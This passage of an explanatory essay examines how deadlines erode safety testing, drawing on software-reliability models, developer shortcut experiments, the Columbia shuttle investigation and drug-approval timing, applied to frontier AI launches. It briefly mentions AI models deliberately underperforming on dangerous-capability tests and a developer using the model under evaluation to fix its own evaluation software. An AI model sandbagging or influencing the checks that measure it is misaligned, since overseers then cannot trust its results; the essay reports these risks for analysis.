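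Halving the expected saving from finding a fault shortens testing as much as doubling the cost of delay. The public may bear much of the harm from a dangerous AI model, so a company that counts only its own losses will stop testing too early even without a deadline. A deadline then shortens the testing further.

The model is more useful for seeing how a deadline distorts a decision than for choosing a release date, because it needs values for a and b, which testers can only estimate from the faults found so far. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, tried the method on 397 faults recorded in a real program, updating the estimates as the faults came in. The formula first recommended release less than halfway to the best release date. With the costs they assumed, releasing the program then would have cost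 about 21% more than releasing it on the best date. Waiting through about 40 further updates would have reduced the excess to less than 1%.

This was a single program, and Nagaraju and Fiondella had to assume that it contained no faults beyond those the testers had found. The result still suggests that a company should distrust the first sign that it has tested enough. The formula is also harder to apply to frontier models because it counts each fault only as the cost of repairing it, and an average repair cost is a poor guide when one of the faults could help someone make a biological weapon.

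### Why developers hide shortcuts

In the Goel-Okumoto model, a single decision-maker knows everything about the testing, but in a real company a manager sets the deadline and other people know whether the work is finished. Robert Austin of Harvard Business School studied this situation in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001).

INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) recounts one of Austin's examples, in which developers installing software in a new factory were running late. They took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

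*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes Austin's model of deadline pressure, a game between two developers who both want to impress the same manager. Each developer has a probability p of getting a deadline that is too short for good work. Developers know whether their own deadline is realistic, but not whether their colleague's is. A developer with an unrealistic deadline can either admit to needing more time or take a shortcut that the manager can't detect.

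A developer who admits a delay suffers a career penalty, C, if their colleague appears to be on time. Shortcuts harm the company's reputation, so each developer loses Q1 if one of them takes a shortcut and Q2 if both do. Austin assumes that C is the largest of the three and Q1 the smallest.

Suppose C is 4 and Q1 is 2, and a developer with an unrealistic deadline expects the colleague to be honest. If 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, the colleague has a 60% chance of finishing on time and making the honest developer look bad. The expected penalty for admitting the delay is therefore 0.6 × 4, or 2.4. The penalty for a shortcut is 2, so the developer takes the shortcut. If 60% of deadlines are unrealistic, the expected penalty for honesty falls to 1.6, so the developer admits the delay. In general, honesty is at least as good as a shortcut when p, the share of deadlines that are unrealistic,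 is at least 1 − Q1/C, which is 50% here.

Austin therefore suggested making deadlines so tight that people miss them all the time and nobody minds admitting it. Managers would plan with a separate, realistic set of dates that includes slack, which is time left unassigned to absorb surprises. The usual way to prevent shortcuts is to add slack to the deadlines themselves. This makes unrealistic deadlines less common, but the ones that remain become more embarrassing to miss.

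The remedy depends on the two developers trusting each other. If one expects the other to take shortcuts, it does better by taking them too, whatever the value of p, because the honest developer would always look bad. In making the prediction, Austin assumes that both developers will settle on honesty once it can benefit them.

Basten and colleagues ran the first experimental tests. In one, 48 students played the game for money over 48 rounds, choosing between high and low quality. In the other, 124 students did simple web programming tasks over 11 rounds. The researchers set the penalties so that shortcuts should have disappeared once half or more of the deadlines were unrealistic. The last column of this table shows the number of recorded shortcuts divided by the total number of decisions and tasks, including those with realistic deadlines.

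| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Students with an unrealistic deadline who chose high quality | Shortcuts as a share of all deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Choices only | 60% | 58% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 56% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 79% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 43% | 26% |
| Programming | 50% | 55% | 24% |
| Programming | 70% | 63% | 27% |
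| Programming | 90% | 60% | 36% |

Students were more willing to protect quality when unrealistic deadlines were very common, as Austin predicted. But shortcuts did not disappear at 50%, and Basten and colleagues accept that the real threshold is higher than the theoretical one. They still conclude that constant aggressive deadlines might improve quality.

The last column gives reason to doubt this. In the programming experiment, students facing unrealistic deadlines 90% of the time took shortcuts on 36% of all tasks, compared with 26% for those facing them 40% of the time. A larger proportion resisted the temptation, but they faced it so much more often that total shortcuts rose. The trend in this experiment was also not statistically significant when the researchers compared pairs of students, which is the safer comparison because partners influence each other. Only the simpler game, at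 its highest level of pressure, supports the remedy.

Jones calls Austin's analysis interesting but sees no practical use for it, because managers can't estimate the penalties. Setting the career penalty very low might also encourage developers to ask for more time whenever they like. Jones suggests regular code reviews instead, since they make it more likely that someone will notice a single developer's shortcut.

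Austin's remedy would be hard to apply to an AI launch date. It works only if people expect to miss the date and the company then gives them the time they need, which is difficult once the company has booked an event and briefed customers. The advice to keep planning dates separate from deadlines is easier to follow. The threshold also suggests another approach. If individual developers cared about quality at least as much as they feared looking late, honesty could be in their interest however rare unrealistic deadlines were. A company can move in that direction by not penalising people who report delays.

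### When pressure helps

Time pressure isn't always harmful in software work. A little can stop people from adding features nobody needs, and many psychologists expect performance to rise with pressure up to a point and then fall. In *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003) found that moderate pressure reduced the time and effort a project took, while too much increased both. They found no significant effect on quality. Kuutila and colleagues treat this result with caution because the paper does not give the number of projects.

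In the papers they reviewed that measured actual outcomes, pressure usually made work more efficient but reduced its quality. They count nine results in favour of greater efficiency, two of them only up to a point, and two against. On quality, nine results show a reduction and three show the opposite. Several results on each side are too weak to distinguish from chance, so these totals exaggerate how much is known, though most of the stronger results also show lower quality.

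Field studies suggest that time pressure lowers software quality. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, more than named any other. Researchers studying one telecommunications company attributed 40% of its defects to time pressure, and 70% of the defects in which the program's method of calculation was wrong or inefficient. Time pressure seems to harm difficult reasoning more than routine work, which is worrying for safety testers because they have to interpret unfamiliar behaviour. In another study, six of eight projects with overly aggressive delivery dates left out quality checks and failed. Because the researchers were studying failures, their results can't show how many projects with tight dates succeed.

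Some field evidence also supports slack. A large software company introduced periods in which developers stopped writing code and had no assigned tasks, so that they could deal with whatever had come up. According to Kuutila and colleagues, the teams with these periods kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. The result comes from only one company, but it favours the ordinary remedy of slack over Austin's.

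These studies support moderate time pressure on development more than on safety testing. The gain is mostly in work done per hour, but the safety of a release depends on how many serious flaws testers find in total. In an experiment with 130 students testing software by hand, those with less time found more defects per hour but fewer in total.

From the same experiment, the researchers also calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects than unhurried testers for the same total effort, though they would report many of the same defects twice.

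### Automated and parallel testing

If a company can add testers or replace them with software, the number of weeks before launch is a weaker measure of how well it tested. The Decoder contrasts six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for the later model o3, and reports OpenAI's 2025 reply that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

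The discovery formula partly supports this argument. The chance of finding a flaw depends on b multiplied by T, so if automation makes testers ten times faster, they can do ten weeks of work in one. Fixed sets of questions or coding tasks, scripted attacks on a model, and programs that score its answers can all speed up this much, because a company can run thousands of them at once on more chips. But OpenAI kept its expert studies to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

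That caution is justified because the formula holds only if testing eventually finds the flaw. If a set of tests can detect only 60% of a model's flaws, running it faster will find those flaws sooner but won't find the other 40%. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed the problems with the model it paused in 2026, so it wrote new ones before restoring staff access.

Human trials are the clearest example of a test that automation can't speed up. To learn whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology, researchers have to watch beginners try. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people worked in a laboratory, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. More participants would have made the result more precise, but each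 would still have needed eight weeks. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. A developer with six weeks for testing could not have run this trial on the model it was about to release.

Some human studies have more flexible schedules. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered biology questions over two months. Researchers could probably finish such a study sooner by using more people and giving each fewer questions, though they would have to recruit and train the extra participants.

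In expert red-teaming, specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses. A company can hire more specialists, and the experiment with hurried testers suggests that this would help. But few people know enough about virology or computer security to do the work well, and testers often need to see how one attack fails before they can design the next. Tests for deliberate misuse may also need specially prepared data and fine-tuning, which is extra training that can bring out abilities a model doesn't normally show.

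Odd results take an unpredictable amount of time to investigate. If a model suddenly scores much lower on a dangerous task, testers must find out whether it lacks the ability, the test is broken or the model is deliberately underperforming. Each answer determines what they check next, so adding investigators doesn't speed up the work proportionally.

AI agents can speed up some of this work, but using them can make the results less trustworthy. The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 has a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure. According to the online analysis *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, the card discloses that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to fix faults in the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could influence the system meant to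 measure it. The disclosure doesn't show that this happened, but it does show that a developer may rely on the model it is supposed to be checking in order to save time.

Automation can also shorten each round of testing and repairing safeguards, but the rounds still have to happen in order.

Suppose half of the six-week testing plan consists of automated evaluations and the other half of work that can't be hurried. Making the automated half ten times faster reduces the total from 6 weeks to 3.3. Even instant evaluations would leave three weeks of work, and the four-week delay in development has left the testers only two. Because only some tests can be sped up, a rule that only sets a minimum number of weeks for testing could be too strict for a company that needs only automated tests and too lenient for one that still has a human trial to run.

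## How a deadline changed safety judgements before the Columbia accident

A deadline can also change how people judge the evidence they already have. The best-documented case is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke apart on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing during re-entry.

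The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) covers schedule pressure in detail because several employees of NASA, the US space agency, raised it with the investigators unprompted. They all talked about a launch planned for more than a year after Columbia's last flight.

### The date for Node 2

NASA planned to launch Node 2, a module of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. Europe and Japan would attach their laboratories to it, and it would complete the American part of a reduced version of the station.

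The station was $4 billion over its projected budget when George W. Bush became president in January 2001, and his administration limited it to this reduced version. In November, a task force suggested saving money by flying the shuttle to the station only four times a year. Shuttle managers worked out that at that rate they could launch Node 2 by February 19, 2004. By all accounts the date was realistic when NASA approved it, and managers assumed they could move it if they had good reason.

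NASA's managers became less willing to move the deadline because of how the government planned to judge the agency. Thomas Young, who headed a task force on the space station, proposed a "performance gate", in which officials would assess NASA's performance and credibility on the station in the autumn of 2003. If they were satisfied, they would consider a larger station. Otherwise, the reduced version would be final. Sean O'Keefe, the deputy director of the White House budget office, accepted the idea for the administration. A week later, the president nominated him to run NASA.

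The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes NASA as "on probation". The agency's new leaders saw an on-time launch of Node 2 as an endorsement of their management, and they dismissed suggestions that the date would be difficult to meet. The task force itself warned in 2002 that the date carried significant risk.

The assessment would take place several months before the Node 2 launch, so to pass it, NASA needed to look as though it was on schedule. This made even a small delay in 2002 or 2003 embarrassing, although there was plenty of time left before the launch.

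### How NASA used up its slack

Before the station, NASA could postpone one shuttle flight and launch others in the meantime. Station flights had to go in a fixed order, because each one carried parts or crew that the next depended on. One employee told the investigators that a one-week delay could grow to a couple of months.

In the summer of 2002, technicians found problems during maintenance on the shuttle Discovery, and NASA grounded the whole fleet. With Discovery out of service for a long overhaul, only two shuttles could fly to the station. Managers decided to modify Columbia, which had never flown to the station, for station work as soon as it returned from its next flight, the research mission STS-107. A delay to STS-107 could now delay Node 2.

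By late summer, meeting the date required ten flights in less than 16 months. Four of them would go to the station in the last five months, a rate of almost ten a year. NASA had flown nine in a year before the Challenger accident of 1986, and investigators had criticized that pace.

Managers recovered time wherever they could:

- They scheduled work over the winter holidays and arranged to hire a third shift.
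- They reduced the scope of some tests on Node 2 and did more tasks in parallel.
- They skipped or deferred some tests that they had previously called requirements.
- They let planned crew stays on the station drift past the agreed limit of 180 days.

Training suffered as well. Seven flight controllers worked on STS-107 without current certification, and NASA had scheduled five of them for the next mission, which left them little time to renew it.

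Managers and staff were constantly reminded of the date. Each month, the heads of the shuttle and station programmes briefed O'Keefe, and typically more than half of their slides were about the days of slack left before Node 2. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver with a clock counting down to February 19, 2004. Employees found it funny because they did not believe NASA could meet the date, but they could also see from it what headquarters cared about.

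By December 2002, the schedule had no slack left. In their slides, managers gave the most probable launch date as between March 19 and April 19, 2004, but kept February 19 as the target. NASA was therefore taking extra risks to meet a date that its managers expected to miss.

The Board criticises NASA for paying little attention to how this schedule was affecting the shuttle programme. It does not object to ambitious schedules in general, which it calls a common sign of a healthy institution.

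### The foam strike on STS-112

The shuttle's external tank held extremely cold fuel, and foam insulation stopped ice from forming on it. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, because the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. The tank shed debris on Columbia's first flight in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Debris then damaged the shuttle on every later flight.

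Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of hand-shaped foam where the shuttle was attached to the tank. When engineers noticed such a loss, NASA normally classified it as an In-Flight Anomaly. Before the next launch, a named part of the agency then had to fix the problem or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or crew.

On October 7, 2002, during the flight STS-112, a piece of ramp foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off and dented one of the booster rockets. The team that reviewed launch photographs recommended classifying it as an In-Flight Anomaly. A board chaired by the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, decided against this and assigned an "action" instead. The engineers responsible for the tank had to find the cause and propose a remedy by December 5, but the next flight, STS-113, was due on November 10. Managers later moved the deadline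 again, until after STS-107. (NASA numbered flights when it planned them, so STS-107 flew after STS-113.)

This was the first time NASA had noticed foam missing from the ramp without classifying it as an In-Flight Anomaly. Even before then, the classification had come to require less in practice, as this selection of foam losses shows.

| Flight | What happened | How NASA handled it |
|---|---|---|
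| STS-7, June 1983 | First known loss from the left ramp | Anomaly, closed after tile repairs with no recorded correction of the cause |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Second known loss | Anomaly, closed after engineers made vent holes in nearby foam |
| STS-50, June 1992 | Third known loss, with the largest area of tile damage in shuttle history | Two anomalies, one closed as an "accepted flight risk" and the other as not a safety issue |
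| STS-87, November 1997 | Foam from another part of the tank, with 308 hits on the shuttle | Anomaly, left open while NASA tried remedies over nine flights |
| STS-112, October 2002 | Ramp foam hit a booster | Action, due after the next launch |

A stricter classification would have threatened the Node 2 date because the schedule had no room for an investigation. STS-113 was also due to bring a crew home from the station. If it slipped beyond early December, the crew would exceed the 180-day limit and NASA would miss the Node 2 date.

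This gave managers a motive, but the evidence that they acted on it is circumstantial. The Board writes that the schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision, but its formal finding says only that the schedule may have begun to influence it. The Board quotes no message in which a manager chose the milder label to save time. The table also suggests another explanation, that managers no longer believed foam was dangerous. An In-Flight Anomaly might not have stopped the flights anyway, since NASA had flown with open foam anomalies before. The schedule and the belief probably reinforced each other, because managers who already thought foam was harmless had little reason to delay a launch to study it, and the lack of time made it convenient not to check.

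Managers accepted poor reasoning before STS-113. At the review on October 31, the tank project argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, that experienced workers had applied it, and that the chance of losing more foam was the same as before. It also said that the ramp's design had not changed, which was false. None of these points explained why the foam had come off.

NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the left ramp would not shed foam on the next flight. It counted only the flights since the last loss it knew of, and it included the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose any foam. One loss in 61 flights with two ramps each is about 0.8%, which would account for the estimate. The Board found that the left ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures of it, or about 10%.

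After the head of safety questioned the tank project's reasoning, participants changed the description of foam loss from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", and then approved the flight. Under the new wording, foam loss counted as a danger, but nobody had to do anything about it before launch.

### What the decision meant for Columbia

The milder classification immediately affected STS-107. NASA's rules required the next readiness review to discuss an unresolved anomaly but not an unfinished action, and the review documents for STS-107 do not mention the foam. Managers approved Columbia's launch without discussing an unexplained problem from two flights earlier.

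Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. The next day, the photograph reviewers saw that a large piece of debris had hit the left wing at high speed. The strike was bigger than any they had seen, and no camera had a clear view of the damage. They asked a manager to obtain pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which the US military could take. Engineers studying the strike made two more requests for pictures on January 21.

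Linda Ham, who led the team managing the flight, also had a senior role in preparing the next one, STS-114, due in about a month. On January 21, she looked up the argument that managers had used to keep flying after STS-112 and told Dittemore in an email that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". Neither had challenged the argument at the October review, which both attended.

According to the Board, Ham was mostly asking about STS-114. If the argument for flying with foam losses failed, NASA's rules would require delaying that flight, which could delay Node 2. A finding that the argument had failed could therefore have both warned managers about Columbia and disrupted their schedule.

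On January 22, NASA asked the military to prepare to take pictures, then withdrew the request within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no, but Ham did not ask the engineers analysing the strike. Notes from the time record Ham's view that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". At the Board's request, NASA later studied whether another shuttle could have rescued the crew or the astronauts could have repaired the wing. The Board concluded that a rescue or repair might have saved the crew.

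Without pictures, the engineers relied on a program called Crater, which estimated how deeply debris would penetrate the tiles. Crater had been tested on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the engineers estimated that this piece was about 1,200 cubic inches. The program predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces. On January 24 they reported that they had found no threat to the flight, but they stressed how uncertain this was. The manager who passed on their findings mentioned the uncertainty briefly, and Ham's team asked no technical questions about it. The official minutes of the meeting do not mention the foam.

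The engineers therefore made a serious technical mistake of their own, which the Node 2 date doesn't explain. The date also doesn't fully explain why managers cancelled the pictures. The managers thought that foam could not seriously damage the wing, misunderstood who wanted the pictures and knew little about what military cameras could see. The link to the date is clearest in the handling of STS-112 and in Ham's attention to the next launch.

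### Who had to prove what

The engineers studying the strike learned that they could have pictures only if they had a "mandatory need" for them. To prove that need, they had to show that the damage might be serious, which they couldn't do without the pictures. When investigators later asked what "mandatory need" meant, most of the engineers shrugged.

NASA normally required people who wanted to fly to show that it was safe. The Board found that during STS-107, managers instead required engineers to prove that it was unsafe. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident had found the same reversal 17 years earlier, when NASA made a contractor prove that a launch would be dangerous.

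This reversal matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that out of 100 launches reviewed, the evidence shows that 70 are safe and 5 are dangerous, and is unclear for the other 25. Then 70 launches go ahead if managers must prove safety, but 95 go ahead if engineers must prove danger.

Now suppose that reviewers have half as much time, and the number of unclear results rises to 50, with 47 launches clearly safe and 3 clearly dangerous. If managers must prove safety, only 47 launches go ahead, so rushing the reviews delays the schedule. If engineers must prove danger, 97 go ahead, more than before. The numbers are invented, but they show why reversing the burden of proof is a problem under schedule pressure: a manager who is short of time then benefits from a hurried review instead of a thorough one.

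Managers can shift the burden of proof without announcing it. NASA's written requirements still placed it on those who wanted to fly, but it shifted as managers asked ordinary questions, such as who had requested the pictures and whether they were really necessary.

### Pressure that managers did not see

When investigators asked whether NASA was under undue pressure to meet the Node 2 date, several senior managers firmly said no. Staff in both the shuttle and station programmes said there was pressure to keep the date, and some worried it might compromise safety. The Board concluded that the weight of evidence supported the staff.

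The managers may have been sincere. Staff worked hard to find extra days and were praised for each one, so a manager would mostly have seen a capable team solving problems. According to the Board, nobody at NASA wanted to be the one to say that they could not make the date. The briefings for O'Keefe showed how much time staff had found, but the people who knew what had been given up to find it were lower down.

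Engineers' concerns about the foam also didn't reach managers. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the analysis, wrote an email calling the refusal to seek pictures "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it. He later explained that sending it would have meant going over the heads of the people in charge. Other engineers said they feared ridicule. After the accident, managers said that engineers with a safety concern had a duty to report it. The Board replied that leaders had at least as great a duty to make that possible, and that managers hadn't heard the concerns partly because they hadn't asked.

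An executive's assurance that there is no schedule pressure is therefore weak evidence. The people whose work has been rushed are better sources, especially if they can answer without their managers finding out.

NASA's first public response to the accident was defensive. In press briefings, the shuttle programme manager discounted foam as a probable cause and said managers were comfortable with their earlier risk assessments. Several managers later said they had made a serious error in accepting the argument for flying STS-113.

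The Board recommended a flight schedule that matched NASA's resources, with regular checks on whether each deadline was adding risk and whether that risk was acceptable. It also wanted an independent technical authority to control safety requirements. NASA's response to the Challenger accident gave reason to doubt that such reforms would last. The agency stopped flying for 32 months and set up a safety office at headquarters, but did not give it the direct authority over safety that the investigators had recommended. The Board found that the schedule pressure had returned by the time of Columbia.

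### How exceptions become routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger accident and described a "normalization of deviance", in which people break a standard, see no harm and gradually come to regard the breach as normal.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past a rubber seal called an O-ring. These seals were not designed to erode, but engineers had found erosion after earlier flights. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that freezing weather might cause the seals to fail, but managers overruled them.

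The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same sequence of decisions in the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The first time something went wrong, engineers studied the damage, decided the shuttle could tolerate it and let the next flight go ahead. That decision became a precedent. When the problem happened again, they treated it as expected, and somewhat worse damage no longer looked very different from what they had already accepted. NASA also lowered the official status of both problems. It had once ranked the booster joint among its most critical parts, and it removed the joint from its list of open problems a month before Challenger's last flight.

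The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, linked this process to deadlines. He wrote that if engineers cannot meet strict safety criteria in time for a launch, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments, the criteria are altered".

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Vaughan's finding that the managers who approved Challenger's launch sincerely believed it was safe. In the Pinto story, by contrast, Ford executives knowingly accepted the danger to save money. In this account, normalization doesn't require anyone to decide that a launch is worth a few lives, so a company that looks only for that kind of cynicism will miss it.

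The mistake in the reasoning is partly statistical. Before STS-113, the tank project pointed to three earlier flights that had lost ramp foam without dangerous damage. If each loss had a 30% chance of causing such damage, the chance of three harmless losses in a row would still be 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Three good outcomes therefore can't rule out a very high risk. The other flights in the project's total of 112 are even weaker evidence of what happens when a large piece comes off the ramp.

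NASA had also had a clear warning in 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis and left more than 700 marks. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later told the investigators that the heat might otherwise have burned through. Controllers had asked the Atlantis crew to inspect the damage with a camera the day after launch, but fourteen years later, after many more safe landings, managers did not ask Columbia's crew to look for damage.

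Normalization can also lower the standard for routine work when staff have too much to do. The shuttle programme lost more than 40% of its budget and workforce in the decade before the accident, and then had to meet a tighter schedule. The process can feed itself:

1. A date stays fixed while the work takes longer than planned.
2. Staff make up the time by shortening a check or leaving out part of it.
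3. Nothing visibly goes wrong, because most checks find nothing serious on most occasions.
4. Managers use the shorter check as the basis for the next plan and assign the saved time to something else.
5. The next delay leaves staff short of time again, and they shorten the check further.

Suppose a check should take ten days, but staff cut it by a fifth each time and each new plan starts from what they did last time. The check takes 8 days, then 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. After four rounds it has lost 59% of its length, but nobody has approved a cut of more than 20% in any one round. Because staff nearly meet each new standard, they appear to be coping, and managers see no need to hire more people or move the date.

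Columbia's history fits parts of this loop. Managers cut tests, praised the people who found ways to save time, and relied on those savings in the next version of the schedule. The Board describes small risks adding up until managers no longer knew how much risk they had accepted in total. The Board did not measure how any single check changed from flight to flight, so the loop is an interpretation of what happened. Comparing every plan with the original ten days, instead of with the previous plan, could interrupt the loop.

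### Does this happen at AI developers?

Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions that led to Challenger exist at the companies building frontier AI. They compare these companies with the organisations behind three disasters: Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They find four shared mechanisms:

- **Production pressure.** People come to see safety work as an obstacle, and those who want to wait have to prove their case.
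- **False assurance from past success.** People take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy.** Information about a danger gets stuck in one part of an organisation because of how it divides its work.
- **Weaker independent oversight.** Regulators come to depend on the companies they are supposed to check.

The first two closely match what happened before Columbia. An AI company that has released five models without a catastrophe may treat that record as evidence that the sixth is safe. This inference would be weaker than NASA's, because NASA was flying the same kind of vehicle each time, while a company releases a new model because it can do things the old one couldn't. Barkett and colleagues say that each new generation of more capable systems needs its own evidence of safety, and that earlier releases should count as "precedent rather than proof".

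But most of their case is an analogy. They say that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this appeared between 2014 and 2018, before any of the launches in question, and discuss in general terms how a race to build AI might unfold. None of the three could show who had to prove what at a particular launch meeting. OpenAI's framework still puts the burden in the right place on paper, since it requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a high-risk model. But NASA's rules were also sound on paper, so the framework doesn't settle whether the burden has shifted in practice.

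The paper also cites events on the public record. Safety researchers have left frontier companies and complained publicly about those companies' priorities, companies have repeatedly revised their safety policies, and OpenAI has published an account of a serious security incident in July 2026. Barkett and colleagues admit that none of this is a "smoking gun". A company might revise its policy because it is lowering its standards or because it has learned something.

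They propose a way to tell the difference. Policies should change after new safety information if companies are learning, and become more permissive after competitors' moves if standards are slipping. Nobody has yet applied this test to the full history of revisions. OpenAI's changes so far fit both explanations. Its 2025 clause allowing weaker requirements if a rival releases a risky model responds to competition, while its 2026 decision to introduce safeguards earlier in development followed the security incident.

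Another limitation is that Barkett and colleagues picked cases with thorough investigations, so all of them ended badly. They accept that such cases can show how normalization works but not how often it leads to an accident. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries. That makes it more plausible that AI companies are susceptible, though it isn't evidence about any particular company.

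Engineers could take a shuttle booster apart and measure how far an O-ring had eroded, but AI developers often can't tell whether a strange result is a warning or normal behaviour, which makes it easier to explain away. However, AI companies employ many people who study these risks and know about Challenger. NASA also knew about Challenger and had reorganized because of it, but still lost Columbia.

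Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on a wider range of accidents in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC is a common measure of how accurately a model sorts things into categories. They argue that a model's good test scores do not establish that the whole system around it, including the people who build, sell and use it, is safe. One of their warning signs is a "permanent rush culture", in which an organisation makes up for delays by cutting safety margins. Their examples include the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986. Operators postponed a safety test until late at night because nearby factories needed electricity to meet their quarterly quotas, and the late shift did not recognise the danger the delay had created.

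For AI, Kroll and colleagues list talk of a race, rapid product cycles and the use of unfinished products as infrastructure. These are recognizable features of the industry, but they do not trace any of them to a particular safety check that a company skipped to meet a launch date. Some of their other AI examples are better documented. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified that the company had ignored its own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Her testimony is evidence that a technology company can disregard bad news, but it does not show that a deadline was the reason.

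Neither paper has evidence comparable to that from Columbia, where investigators could read internal emails, meeting transcripts and slides showing the number of days remaining. They got this access only because seven people had died. Outsiders would need similar records to judge an AI launch.

Kroll and colleagues describe a practice in the software industry that keeps the burden of proof in the right place. Engineers who keep large internet services running often work with an "error budget", an amount of failure that company leaders agree to in advance. For example, a service that may be unavailable for 0.1% of the time has a budget of about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used this up, the engineers can hold back new features until it is more reliable. Leaders can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.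 Because everyone agreed on the limit before a launch was at stake, the engineers don't have to prove that the next feature will cause a failure.

NASA's managers had no such limit for foam. After each loss, they decided how much was acceptable when the next launch was already scheduled. An AI developer could set its limits before it chooses a launch date. Setting them would be harder than for an internet service, because nobody can measure a model's danger in minutes, and a budget that permits some failures makes little sense for catastrophic ones. Companies also keep error budgets partly because they lose money when their services stop working. Kroll and colleagues expect that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment will have to come from outside the company, for example through regulation.

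## Measured effects of deadlines and targets on safety outside AI

Accident reports cover only failures, so they can't show how much a deadline adds to the risk. STS-113, the shuttle mission before Columbia's final flight, flew in late 2002 under the same schedule pressure and landed safely, so no board investigated it.

If an industry runs 1,000 projects, 800 of them in a hurry, and 1% end in an accident whether or not people hurry, investigators will find schedule pressure in eight of their ten accident reports. If hurrying instead doubles the risk to 2%, they will find it in 16 of 18. Someone who read only the reports would see schedule pressure in 80% of accidents in the first case and 89% in the second, and would probably blame it in both, although hurrying raises the risk only in the second.

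To tell the two cases apart, researchers need the accident rate among projects that had enough time. Large samples can provide it because they include the successes. But they usually contain only dates and outcomes, without the emails and meeting notes that would explain a bad decision.

Drug approval suits this kind of study because regulators record the date of every approval and then collect reports of harm for years. It also resembles an AI launch, since experts must decide whether a product is safe enough before the public uses it, but a drug regulator, unlike an AI developer, doesn't sell the product it judges.

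### Drug approvals in December

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020; final version published in an economics journal in 2021), Cohen, Gurun and Li looked for informal deadlines in drug approvals. They collected 3,312 approved US applications from 1980 to 2016, and 4,871 approvals from the European Union, several of its member states, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea from 1980 to 2014.

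December had 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% for an even spread across the year. Regulators also approved about 50% more drugs from the 21st to the end of each month than in either of the first two ten-day periods. That last period is slightly longer on average, but this accounts for only about four percentage points of the difference.

Approvals also rose before holidays, but only where people celebrate them. In the week before Thanksgiving, they rose in the United States but not elsewhere. In the week before Lunar New Year, they rose in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or Europe.

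The official targets don't explain this pattern. They give regulators a set number of days to review each application, which differs by country. Cohen and colleagues found no agency with a quota for the calendar year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports its output for a financial year ending in September, so a quota would have produced a rush in September. Cohen and colleagues conclude that reviewers want to finish pending work before a natural break, which makes the December dates similar to an internal milestone, though no manager announced one.

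To see whether these drugs were less safe, they counted reports of suspected side effects, which come from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The table converts their main estimates into percentages, with 95% confidence intervals (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) in brackets.

| When regulators approved the drug | Difference in US reports | Difference in EU reports |
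|---|---|---|
| December | +23% (0% to +51%) | +18% (+6% to +32%) |
| From the 21st of any month | +24% (+8% to +42%) | +8% (0% to +17%) |
| Week before Thanksgiving | +144% (+38% to +331%) | −27% (−48% to +2%) |

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more adverse event reports in both the US and Europe. The Thanksgiving estimate is far larger, but it is based on only one week a year, and its range is too wide for the exact figure to mean much.

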